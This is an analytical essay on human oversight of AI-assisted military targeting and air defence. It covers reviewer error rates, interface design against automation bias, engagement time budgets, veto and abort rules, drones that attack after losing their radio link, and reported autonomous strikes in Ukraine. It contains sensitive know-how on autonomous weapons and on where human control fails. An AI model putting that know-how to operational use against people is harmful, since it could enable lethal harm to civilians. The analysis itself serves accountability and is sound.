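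An army could at best estimate what share of its approved strikes were wrong. It could not calculate s or d, the two terms that describe the reviewer, because both depend on knowing which of the refused nominations were wrong. Without s and d, it could not tell a reviewer who stops most of the errors from one who refuses nominations almost at random.

Even when the truth is known, there are few software errors from which to estimate d. Suppose an army establishes what was really there in 200 nominations and finds that the software was wrong in ten. If the reviewer caught six of the ten, the 95 per cent confidence interval for d would run from about 26 to 88 per cent. An exercise can include more errors than real operations, which makes the estimate more precise, but reviewers may be more alert when they expect mistakes.

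Reviewers also have less chance to improve. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. An analyst who refuses too many real targets may never find out that any of them were real, while one wrongful strike may lead to an inquiry.

Conditions also change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers who installed Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites had to adjust its threshold because the live cases differed from the earlier ones. An enemy, unlike a cancer, will try to disguise its launchers if it learns how the software recognises them. Measurements of a, s and d from before that change could be badly out of date.

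The percentages from medicine therefore should not be used to predict error rates in war. The tendency to overlook what the software has not marked is more likely to carry over, because analysts searching video face much the same visual task as radiologists. A cell could borrow from the British study by having an analyst search some footage without seeing the software's nominations, then comparing the analyst's list with the software's. This would also keep the analyst in practice.

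A useful estimate would take a while to produce. In the invented example, the software missed two launchers among 1,000 vehicles. If the analyst searched a random tenth of the vehicles, the sample would have only a 19 per cent chance of containing at least one of those launchers. After 50 such batches, the samples would contain about ten of the 100 missed launchers, provided that the enemy had not changed its methods.

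## What should the interface show, and what should it ask of the operator?

A reviewer who sees the software's nominations can skip the work of deciding what is in the footage, which an analyst would otherwise have to do alone. The design of the screen affects how often this happens. Puscas names three properties an interface needs to support control: observability (the operator can see the machine's status), predictability (the operator can anticipate its behaviour) and directability (the operator can influence it). Some design measures pursue these properties by showing operators more about the machine, while others make operators do more of the thinking.

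A simpler display is not always better. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 called for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, and Puscas warns that people may take such wording to mean that interfaces should be simple. Many specialists in the field think a simple display only hides the system's complexity from its user.

### Plans, reasons and expected outcomes

Transparency is how much the interface shows about what the machine is doing, why, and with what confidence. A widely used model by Jessie Chen and colleagues divides it into three levels. At level 1, the display shows the machine's goal and proposed plan. Level 2 adds the reasons for the plan, and level 3 adds the expected outcome. For example, software that plans missions for uncrewed vehicles might propose sending a boat to search a harbour (level 1), explain that the boat uses less fuel than a drone (level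 2), and predict that it will arrive in 20 minutes, or 30 in fog (level 3).

Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle through eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. Software recommended a main plan and a backup for each mission. It was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. As transparency increased, participants performed better and trusted the software more, without taking longer or having a higher workload.

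Later work suggests that much of the gain comes from accepting good advice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of detection. Software recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. A basic display showed how much weight each factor carried, and a fuller one added charts of the software's calculations and the conditions, such as rain, that it had taken into account. With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and reported less workload, but they did not reject wrong advice more often.

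This is surprising, because the fuller display contained the evidence of each mistake. If the software had overlooked rain, for example, its chart lacked the rain symbol shown on the map. Students had up to 25 seconds to compare the two, and they learned after every mission whether the software had been right. Some correct recommendations also contained harmless errors, so a faulty chart did not always mean a wrong recommendation. Many students may still have treated the charts as a sign of the software's competence instead of checking them.

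Other evidence on accuracy is mixed. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from the fuller display in two more studies of the vehicle task, although their pooled analysis of all their work with that task still favoured that display. When participants could choose how much to see, they picked the fuller display for 41 per cent of missions, more often for those that seemed difficult, but having the choice did not make them more accurate. The benefit may also depend on how well a person can control their attention (*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity*, 2025).

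Extra information can also burden the operator. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had 24 US Army aviators perform four tasks at once, with automation that adapted to their estimated workload. Displays that showed the automation's status and reasons increased the aviators' workload and reduced their understanding of the situation. The researchers recommend hiding this information by default and showing it on demand or in selected phases of a flight. They also found that aviators understood the situation better when they could choose whether to hand over a task to the automation.

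The students had a single task, and the extra information was directly relevant to it. The aviators had to absorb the extra information while doing all their other tasks. A targeting cell with several minutes for each nomination is more like the students, while a missile-defence crew under attack is more like the aviators.

### Confidence figures

Software can attach a confidence figure to its advice, estimating the chance that it is right. Puscas doubts that a display reading "87% probability that X is a legitimate target" would help an operator much, because the operator would still have to work out whether 87 per cent is enough to attack and what the other 13 per cent means.

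The figure is useful only with a threshold. Let p be the chance that the target is real, W the harm of striking a civilian vehicle, and L the harm of letting a real target go. Approving the nomination has an expected harm of (1 − p)·W, and refusing it has an expected harm of p·L. Approval therefore does less harm only if

p > W/(W + L)

If a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a lost target, the probability that the target is valid must exceed 91 per cent, so 87 per cent is too low. If it is five times as bad, the threshold is 83 per cent and 87 per cent is enough. A reviewer cannot get that ratio from the screen, and the law of armed conflict imposes duties of precaution that this calculation leaves out.

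The figure must also be well calibrated, so that 87 per cent of the nominations labelled "87%" are real targets. In the invented example of 1,000 vehicles, a careless designer might label every nomination "90%" because the software found 90 per cent of the launchers, even though only about 47 per cent of its nominations were launchers.

Figures that are right on average can also mislead. Suppose 98 per cent of nominations are correct in open country and 58 per cent are correct under trees, and four in five come from open country. A "90%" label on every nomination would be accurate overall but far too high for those under trees. A reviewer using the 83 per cent threshold would approve them all.

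Even accurate confidence labels may not improve decisions. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, about half the students saw such labels with the software's advice. Advice labelled "highly" confident was right 90 per cent of the time, and advice labelled "somewhat" confident was right 60 per cent of the time. These students relied less on the less confident advice, so they rejected more of it both when it was wrong and when it was right. Overall, they did no better than students who saw no labels.

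An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter had better results. Pilots who saw the software's changing confidence while dealing with ice in flight were less prone to automation bias than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25 per cent of the time, so always rejecting it was a good strategy, and some pilots did. Advice that is right 60 per cent of the time is still worth following if wrongly accepting it and wrongly rejecting it are equally bad and the operator knows nothing more. In that case, a low-confidence label helps only if it prompts the operator to look closer and find new information.

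Confidence figures may be more useful for deciding what to examine first. One participant in Faas and colleagues' workshops wanted to begin with the AI's lowest-confidence grades, "where they need me most". This is a sensible use of limited time, but it would put a convincing decoy at the bottom of the list, because the software would misidentify it with high confidence. Users may also dislike seeing uncertainty. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of a vehicle-management interface, showing uncertainty appeared to reduce usability even though performance improved.

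### Why explanations can make errors harder to catch

An explanation gives the reasons for one piece of advice, for example by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the result. In theory, a reviewer can use it to spot faulty reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people, who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Earlier studies had mostly used AI that was much more accurate than the participants, which left people little to add, so Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI and people were about equally accurate.

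People working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone in every condition. But explanations did not significantly improve performance over showing only the AI's advice and confidence. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, because they made people more likely to accept the advice either way.

In a pilot study with beer reviews, the researchers also highlighted the words that counted against the AI's answer. This reduced the extra reliance on wrong advice, but people were less accurate overall than when they saw only the supporting words. In the main study, they showed both sides only when the AI was unsure, and this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

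Targeting software often combines several kinds of data, so a designer might show a separate assessment based on each. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this with 240 people who judged whether used cars were overpriced. An AI assessed each car from photographs, specifications, and both together. Some participants saw only the combined verdict, and others also saw the two separate ones. Half of each group received written explanations. The combined verdict was right 75 per cent of the time.

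| What participants saw | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |

Separate verdicts made people more willing to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Explanations also made them more willing to follow correct advice, but rejections of wrong advice fell only slightly, and that drop was not statistically significant. Since most of the advice was correct, following it more often slightly improved decisions. Still, participants were right only 62 to 67 per cent of the time, depending on what they saw, and would have done better by always following the AI.

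Participants trusted the AI more when the photographs and the specifications agreed, but did not react when they disagreed. The extra trust was unjustified, because the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was equally accurate in both cases. Agreement between a camera and a radio intercept would normally be real evidence if the two are independent. The failure to react to conflict is more worrying for a targeting cell. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, explaining the conflict, and stating what it means for the system's reliability.

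Puscas adds that explanations can take too long to read in combat, and that many existing tools make sense only to experts in machine learning. A fully explained system could also leave the operator with all the blame for an error, because the screen would have shown the reasons for it.

### Making the reviewer do some of the work

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think about the case. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. Examples include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis, and rules requiring doctors to consider an alternative.

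In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three forcing designs with designs that showed an AI's advice immediately. The 199 online participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. One forcing design made participants answer before they saw the advice and then reconsider, another made them click a button to see it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

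| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people resist wrong advice, but people using them still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no strong reason to choose one over another.

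They also seem to have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Accuracy across all meals was almost unchanged, which implies that it fell from about 72 to 67 per cent after correct advice. Again, whether such a trade-off is worthwhile in a weapon system depends on how the harm of a wrongful strike compares with that of a lost target.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an army that chose its interface by user satisfaction could end up with one that lets more errors through. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the forcing designs on average, although both they and other participants got better at identifying the right ingredient after wrong advice.

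Of the three designs, answering first makes the best use of a reviewer's time, because a reviewer who is waiting may do nothing. A delay may also help little once the advice is visible. Mishra and colleagues made participants spend at least 20 seconds on each car with the advice on the screen, and the participants still followed about 61 per cent of the wrong advice. But answering first also takes time. If it adds one minute to a three-minute review, a cell that receives 60 nominations an hour has 240 minutes of work each hour and needs six reviewers instead of five.

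A reviewer's first judgment depends on the evidence behind it, so reviewers need access to the raw sensor data. Puscas describes studies of reconnaissance drones in which operators wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it where they needed to look without steering the aircraft. A reviewer could use a similar control to look around a nominated vehicle instead of judging one cropped picture. But access alone is not enough. The students in the vehicle experiment had the correct conditions on their map and still missed errors. It may be better to ask a question that the reviewer can answer only from the footage, such as which way the vehicle is facing. A British defence study cited by Puscas similarly suggests having operators search for particular objects to keep them engaged.

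The buttons affect what reviewers think their job is. In workshops by Faas and colleagues, one participant said that the familiar format of the answers had led them back to grading the tests themselves. Two of the four groups then designed screens without an accept or reject button for each test, leaving only a button to finish the whole task. This could work for grades, which stand unless someone changes them. In a targeting cell, the same design would let a strike go ahead because nobody had objected.

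### A screen for one nomination

Suppose the software nominates a rocket launcher under trees as a target at 14:40. The reviewer has four minutes to review it on a screen with two pages. The first page shows footage without the software's label, and the second opens once the reviewer has recorded a judgment. The entries in the table are invented. "Evidence" means experiments on other tasks, since none of the experiments described above tested a targeting cell.

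| Element | What the reviewer sees or does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First look | Moves around unlabelled footage, then records "launcher", "other military", "civilian" or "cannot tell" | Evidence |
| Source and age | Drone video, 14:02, 38 minutes old. Radio intercept, 13:40, collected independently | Mostly judgment |
| Contrary evidence | No crew or supply vehicles seen. Lorries carrying pipes use this road | Some evidence |
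| Civilians nearby | Two houses within 150 metres. Last observed 14:02. Interiors not visible | Judgment |
| Limits of testing | Under trees, 7 of 12 test nominations were launchers. No tests with pipe lorries | Judgment |
| Decision | "Approve", "reject" or "get more information", with equal effort and no default | Judgment |
| Record | Both judgments, the reason, and what was on the screen | Judgment |

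If every vehicle in the queue is a nomination, reviewers know before they look at the first page that the software has selected it. The meal experiment did not have this weakness. The cell could mix in some vehicles that the software did not nominate, which would also help to find launchers it had missed. Bainbridge warned that artificial failures make operators distrust a machine, but these would be real vehicles. Adding twelve an hour, at one minute each, would bring the workload to 252 reviewer-minutes an hour, which six reviewers could just manage if each were busy 70 per cent of the time. Five in six items would still be nominations, so this would only weaken the hint.

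The age of the data matters because targets move. In 38 minutes, a lorry going 30 kilometres an hour could travel 19 kilometres, and another vehicle could park in its place. The source line should also show whether one report prompted another. If analysts searched the radio intercepts only because the video had suggested a launcher, the agreement between the two sources is weaker evidence than it seems. The used-car experiment gives some reason to think reviewers would overlook this, but it did not test whether a warning would help.

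Of the items on the second page, contrary evidence has the most direct support, though that support is weak. In Bansal and colleagues' pilot, people relied less on wrong advice when they saw both sides, but their accuracy fell. The used-car experiment suggests that a bare "sources disagree" would achieve little. The screen should therefore show the most plausible alternative and what would settle the matter, such as a view of the vehicle from the other side. If the field is empty, the screen should show whether someone searched and found nothing or nobody searched.

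The same distinction matters even more for civilians. "No civilians detected" could mean that a camera watched an empty street for an hour, or that it passed over once and could not see indoors. The screen should show the area observed, when and for how long, along with the area the weapon is expected to affect. The reviewer needs this prediction as well as the reasons for the strike, and it corresponds to level 3 of Chen's model. The case for including it is based on what the reviewer has to decide, because the experiments did not measure civilian harm or how well people judged it.

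A count shows the limits of testing better than a percentage does. Seven correct nominations out of 12 is 58 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 28 to 85 per cent, so "58%" alone would hide how little anyone knows about the software's performance under trees. The warning should appear only when it applies to the current nomination, because reviewers would probably stop reading one that appeared every time. Developers may be slow to supply this information. An expert interviewed by Puscas said engineers tend to emphasise where a system works best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses.

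Approving and rejecting should each take the same number of clicks and require a short reason. If only rejection required a reason, a tired reviewer would have an incentive to approve. A nomination should expire if nobody decides in time. The "get more information" option needs someone available to collect the information, or it will become a slow way of rejecting. The screen should not show how many nominations have been cleared, since a count could reward speed. The groups in Faas and colleagues' study mostly liked progress bars, but one group added a bar and then removed it.

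The record should keep the reviewer's first judgment separate from the final decision. Supervisors could then see how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the software's label, and in which direction, even when nobody learns what the vehicle was. A reviewer who always switches to match the software adds little, but one who never switches may be either ignoring useful advice or very good at the job. The cell would need test cases with known answers to tell which.

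The system should create most of the record automatically, because typing takes time and, as Bainbridge noted, people can fill in a log without thinking about what they write. The record should include the software version, the exact contents of the screen, the time spent on each page and the number of nominations waiting. Without these details, investigators could tell that a reviewer had approved a wrongful strike, but not whether the reviewer had the information and time to recognise the mistake.

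## What can a person control when there are only seconds to act?

A targeting cell can give a reviewer four minutes and a screen with two pages. A missile-defence crew has only the time between detecting a missile and the last moment an interceptor can stop it, and the equipment uses up part of that time. How much the crew controls depends on how many seconds remain and on what the battery does if nobody presses a button.

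### A time budget for one missile

Suppose a battery's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, flying straight towards it at 300 metres per second. The battery cannot intercept anything closer than 3 kilometres, so the missile reaches that limit in 40 seconds. The computer needs 8 seconds to form a track, and the interceptor needs 12 seconds to reach the missile. This leaves 20 seconds for a person. The figures are illustrative and do not describe a real battery. The general formula is

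time for a person = (D − R)/v − T − F

where D is the detection range, R is the minimum intercept range, v is the missile's speed, T is the time needed to form a track and F is the interceptor's flight time. Faster missiles use up the budget quickly.

| Missile speed | Time to reach 3 km | Time left for a person |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 400 m/s | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
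| 600 m/s | 20 seconds | None |
| 1,000 m/s | 12 seconds | −8 seconds |

If an operator needs 10 seconds to judge a track, they can approve each shot against missiles flying at up to 400 metres per second. Between 400 and 600, only automatic firing is fast enough. Above 600, automatic firing is also too late, because tracking and interception alone take longer than the missile takes to arrive. Removing the operator would therefore not help against the missile flying at 1,000 metres per second. A radar that detected it at 43 kilometres would restore the full 20 seconds.

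Even with a slow missile, the operator may not get all of the 20 seconds. If the crew wants time for a second shot, it needs another 12 seconds of flight and perhaps 3 seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed, which leaves the operator 5 seconds. If ten missiles arrive together and one operator must approve each shot, the operator has 2 seconds for each.

### Approving a shot or stopping one

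When the battery needs approval for each engagement, the operator decides whether to fire at a particular track. To decide, the operator needs evidence beyond the computer's label that the track is hostile, and a clear display of how much time is left. If time runs out, the battery holds fire and a real missile may get through.

Approval can also become automatic in practice. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, says operators nearly always face pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* recommends treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning. Such rates could also mean the machine is nearly always right.

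With a veto, the battery fires when a time window closes unless the operator stops it. The operator has to decide whether anything is wrong with the proposed shot, so the display should draw attention to evidence against it, such as a friendly flight plan along the same route. The veto fails if the operator is looking at another track or doesn't realise that the window has opened. The window must also fit within the time available. Cummings and Mitchell gave the operators of their simulated drones 30 seconds to veto a shot, which is longer than this crew has.

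The choice between approval and veto matters most when the operator runs out of time. Suppose the battery labels 100 tracks as missiles, of which 95 are missiles and five are friendly aircraft. The operator reaches the right answer in time for 60 per cent of each group and reaches no answer for the rest. If the battery needs approval to fire, it lets 38 missiles through and shoots down no aircraft. If it fires unless the same operator vetoes, it fires at all 95 missiles but also at two aircraft. The veto does less harm if shooting down an aircraft is less than 19 times as bad as letting a missile through.

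### Limits set before the attack

A commander can also decide in advance where a weapon may attack, for how long, how many times, and against what types of target. For example, a crew might let the battery fire automatically for ten minutes, in one sector, only at steeply descending tracks, and with no more than four interceptors. The person is then approving a rule that the machine will apply to targets nobody has seen yet.

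| Limit | What the commander needs to know | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Who is there and who could enter | Civilians move in, or a navigation error takes the weapon outside |
| Duration | How quickly the situation changes | It changes sooner than expected |
| Target type | What else the software could mistake for the target | A friendly or civilian object matches the description |
| Number of shots | How many real targets to expect | The weapon spends its shots on decoys or repeats one mistake |

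A cap of four interceptors limits the damage from a faulty classification rule, but it does not make any of the four shots more accurate. A narrow description of the target might improve accuracy, but only if the commander knows what else fits the description. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado was applying a rule about target type that the Tornado met.

The Department of Defense directive sets two of these limits, time and area, as policy. Testing and training must give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

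### Changing modes and calling off a shot

Crews can switch between these arrangements, but each switch needs a rule for engagements already under way. Suppose a crew changes from automatic to semi-automatic mode while three tracks are waiting. The computer could finish those engagements, or it could send the operator three approval requests at once. Either might be reasonable, but the operator has to know which will happen. Taking over also uses some of the time available to act.

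Switching to automatic mode carries the opposite risk, that the battery fires before anyone expects it to. Before the operator confirms the change, the display could list every track the battery would engage immediately. It could do the same before an operator readies a launcher in automatic mode, the step that led to the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003.

Under adaptive autonomy, a task passes between the operator and the machine as circumstances change. Defence Online's *Trust in the ‘Second Machine-Age’* reports that users saw considerable merit in the idea, though it gives no figures. It suggests that people could take control when life-or-death decisions must be made quickly, but a person can contribute least when there is least time to decide. A battery could instead fire only with the operator's approval when more than 10 seconds remain, and automatically when fewer do.

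This rule would preserve human judgment for slower tracks, which are also more likely to be aircraft. But it would change the operator's job in the middle of an attack, and an enemy who knew the rule could send fast decoys to push the battery into automatic mode. A crew could reduce confusion by choosing the mode before an attack, based on the missiles it expects, and by announcing every change.

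An abort command gives the operator more time because the operator can keep deciding after launch. Against the missile flying at 600 metres per second, the crew has no time to approve a shot, but the interceptor is in the air for 12 seconds. If an abort takes 2 seconds to work, the operator still has the 10 seconds needed to judge the track. However, the battery would have to launch at every apparent missile, including false ones, and a mistaken abort would leave no time for another shot. The method also works only if the interceptor can receive the command.

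### When the radio link fails

A veto or an abort is useless if the weapon cannot receive it. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand what a drone will do when jamming or terrain cuts its radio link. There are four main possibilities:

- *Stop.* The drone lands, crashes or disarms itself. The operator loses the attack, and probably the drone.
- *Wait or return.* It circles or flies back until the link recovers. This needs fuel and some way to navigate.
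- *Finish.* It continues towards a target that the operator has already selected.
- *Search.* It looks for a target that fits its instructions.

Under the US directive, a drone that finishes an attack after losing its link is still semi-autonomous if a person selected the target, but it is autonomous if it searches for a target itself. The directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure. It also requires a weapon that can no longer operate within its limits to stop or get further input from the operator, so a weapon without a link has to stop.

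Most drones in Ukraine depend on a continuous link, and Bondar and Mande of CSIS write that drones that lose it fall out of the sky or drift off course. Software that finishes the attack without the link is meant to solve this. It covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Such software was still rare in 2024, when Ukraine ordered nearly 2 million drones. Only about 10,000 of them definitely had AI guidance.

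CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of attacks from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, and that one or two drones could do work that had taken eight or nine. These figures draw on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have reasons to present the technology favourably, and they count a strike within a "reasonable radius" as a success. Operators still decided whether to attack and could override the software, at least while the link to the drone lasted.

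According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), Ukraine's Khartia brigade uses newer drones called Bumblebees, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. The drones can pick out a particular target, lock on to it and complete the attack with or without a pilot, even under jamming.

Once a drone locks on, nobody can call it off, so the distance at which it locks on determines how long it flies beyond recall. At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second, it covers the last 100 metres in 4 seconds and the last kilometre in 40. Little can change in 4 seconds, but in 40 someone walking briskly could cover 60 metres and reach the target before the drone does.

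### The test near Bakhmut

The best-known report of drones searching for people to kill concerns a 2024 Ukrainian test, which New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (June 2026) made public. The source, Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then began searching for targets by themselves, according to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*.

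Nobody could watch or stop the drones. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "There is no connection to the drone at all." People later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, says Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for the deaths. Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and its defence ministry requires a person to verify targets in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the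 last step.

His account of the deaths is plausible, because a drone needs only modest software to recognise a truck or a person and fly into it. But he is one witness with a stake in the matter, and the evidence that might settle it was probably never recorded. The later flights could show only what had been hit. Without video from the attack, nobody could tell which drone had hit whom, whether another weapon had caused some of the damage, or whether a soldier had been trying to surrender.

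If the account is right, people controlled the area and the number of drones, but apparently set little limit on the type of target. Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill everything they saw. Whoever launched them relied on information that was at least ten minutes old when the search began, and a truck can drive several kilometres in that time.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

There is more evidence for the attack on Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026, although most of it comes from one side in the war. A Russian Molniya, a small winged drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times investigated the attack with help from Ukrainian officials and drone specialists who had examined the wreckage. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian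 AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the newspaper's evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. The one in the Zaporizhzhia drone was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said it held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise.

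The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody could steer the drone or call it off. They are weaker evidence of how it chose a target, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need an antenna either. The evidence about targeting comes mainly from the code, as the Ukrainian experts described it. Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the newspaper's photographs were its product, but this does not show what they were doing. The reporters had photographed wreckage from two other drones, and the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

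According to the Ukrainian account, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, find a propane tank there and attack it. Ruberry (2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*) and others called the drone fully autonomous, but it is a borderline case under the American definitions. If the operators' target was the station, choosing a tank there was close to choosing the point of impact, which a semi-autonomous weapon may do. If the drone would have attacked any propane tank it recognised, the operators had specified only a type of target, and the drone was an autonomous weapon.

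The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station, and Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that it hit a wall, so it does not seem to have mistaken the victims for a target. A pilot watching the video might have avoided the building or broken off the attack, though pilots also crash. But a successful attack would have blown up the station's propane tanks in a city, which could have killed more people. People chose the station before launch, and that choice put civilians in the most danger.

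More such attacks are likely. According to Meduza, Ukraine says Russia has been testing these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, and Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is testing its own systems that select targets in Crimea.

### Speed and stale information

The military case for acting without approval is strongest in air defence. An operator who has 20 seconds to stop ten incoming missiles or drones, and needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, can approve only two, so the other eight get through. The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for every interception in such an attack can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules set beforehand. Its example is Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor that destroys incoming drones without approval for each one. American policy also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases,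 ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks from the senior review required of most autonomous weapons, provided that they target equipment and not people.

Small Wars Journal warns that if one army fields swarms that attack without approval, its opponents will feel compelled to automate their defences to keep up, which could let fighting escalate before anyone can intervene.

The main objection to limits set beforehand is that they reflect what someone knew at the time. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (2026), León Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes this point about jammed drones, arguing that once the link is lost, only what people entered before launch still applies. He writes that the Zaporizhzhia operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

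Information goes out of date faster in busier areas. If civilians arrive at random at an average rate r, the chance that at least one has arrived by time t is 1 − e^(−rt). The rates in the next table are invented.

| Time since anyone checked | One arrival an hour | Ten arrivals an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.6% | 5% |
| 2 minutes | 3% | 28% |
| 10 minutes | 15% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 63% | More than 99% |

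A ten-minute limit might therefore be acceptable over an empty field but reckless on a street where ten people arrive every hour. A drone could also have instructions to break off if its camera detected people near the target. This would help people the software recognised, but not people behind a wall or under a roof.

The type of scene matters as well as its age. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that close combat on the ground requires judgments about intent that software cannot make. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. While leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, Ramos authorised fire at the wrong location after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. Two Rangers were wounded. The case shows that human judgment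 can fail even with a good deal of information, and Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped. This is better evidence for using machines to check people than for his claim that machines can never judge such scenes.

Speed is also a poor reason for letting a drone search for a propane tank, which would still be there an hour later. The reasons in that case are jamming and the danger to operators. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. These pressures are serious, but stopping has different consequences for a drone than for a defensive battery. If the battery holds fire, a missile may kill the people it defends. When an attack drone stops because it has lost its link, the loss may be a machine costing as little as $400, though it is greater if soldiers were relying on the drone to stop an assault.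 Even then, a drone that finishes an attack on a target its operator has already selected would meet much of the need without searching for targets itself.

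## How do people and AI share the work of choosing targets?

A targeting cell normally has far more time than a missile-defence crew, but armies buy targeting software largely to shorten that time. The United States used such software on a large scale in its 2026 war against Iran, and Israel has used it in Gaza. Most public accounts of both campaigns rely on anonymous officials, which makes it hard to separate what the software did from what people did with it.

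### From sensor data to approval

A nomination can begin either when software spots something in new sensor data, such as a vehicle in a satellite image, or when staff take a fixed site from a list that intelligence agencies have built up over years. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the American military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets, not for fixed sites it has already identified.

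People have to vet and approve both kinds. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes the American procedure. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for keeping its record current. After staff nominate a target, legal advisers review it and a commander, usually a three-star officer, approves or rejects it.

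The Maven Smart System connects these steps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the version that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed. This version highlights images for analysts, carries requests up the chain of command, passes approved targets to firing units and stores damage assessments. In planning for Iran, according to the Post, Maven also suggested targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. The table lists these functions beside the questions left to people.

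| Step | What software does | What people still have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Highlights possible military objects | Whether the label is right, and what the software missed |
| Locating | Supplies coordinates and earlier records | Whether they refer to the right building, and how old they are |
| Vetting | Brings the evidence together and shows warnings | Whether current evidence shows military use |
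| Legal review | Delivers the file to a lawyer | Whether the strike is lawful and who might be hurt |
| Ranking | Orders the targets and helps match weapons to them | Whether the strike is worth making, and whether another time or weapon would do less harm |
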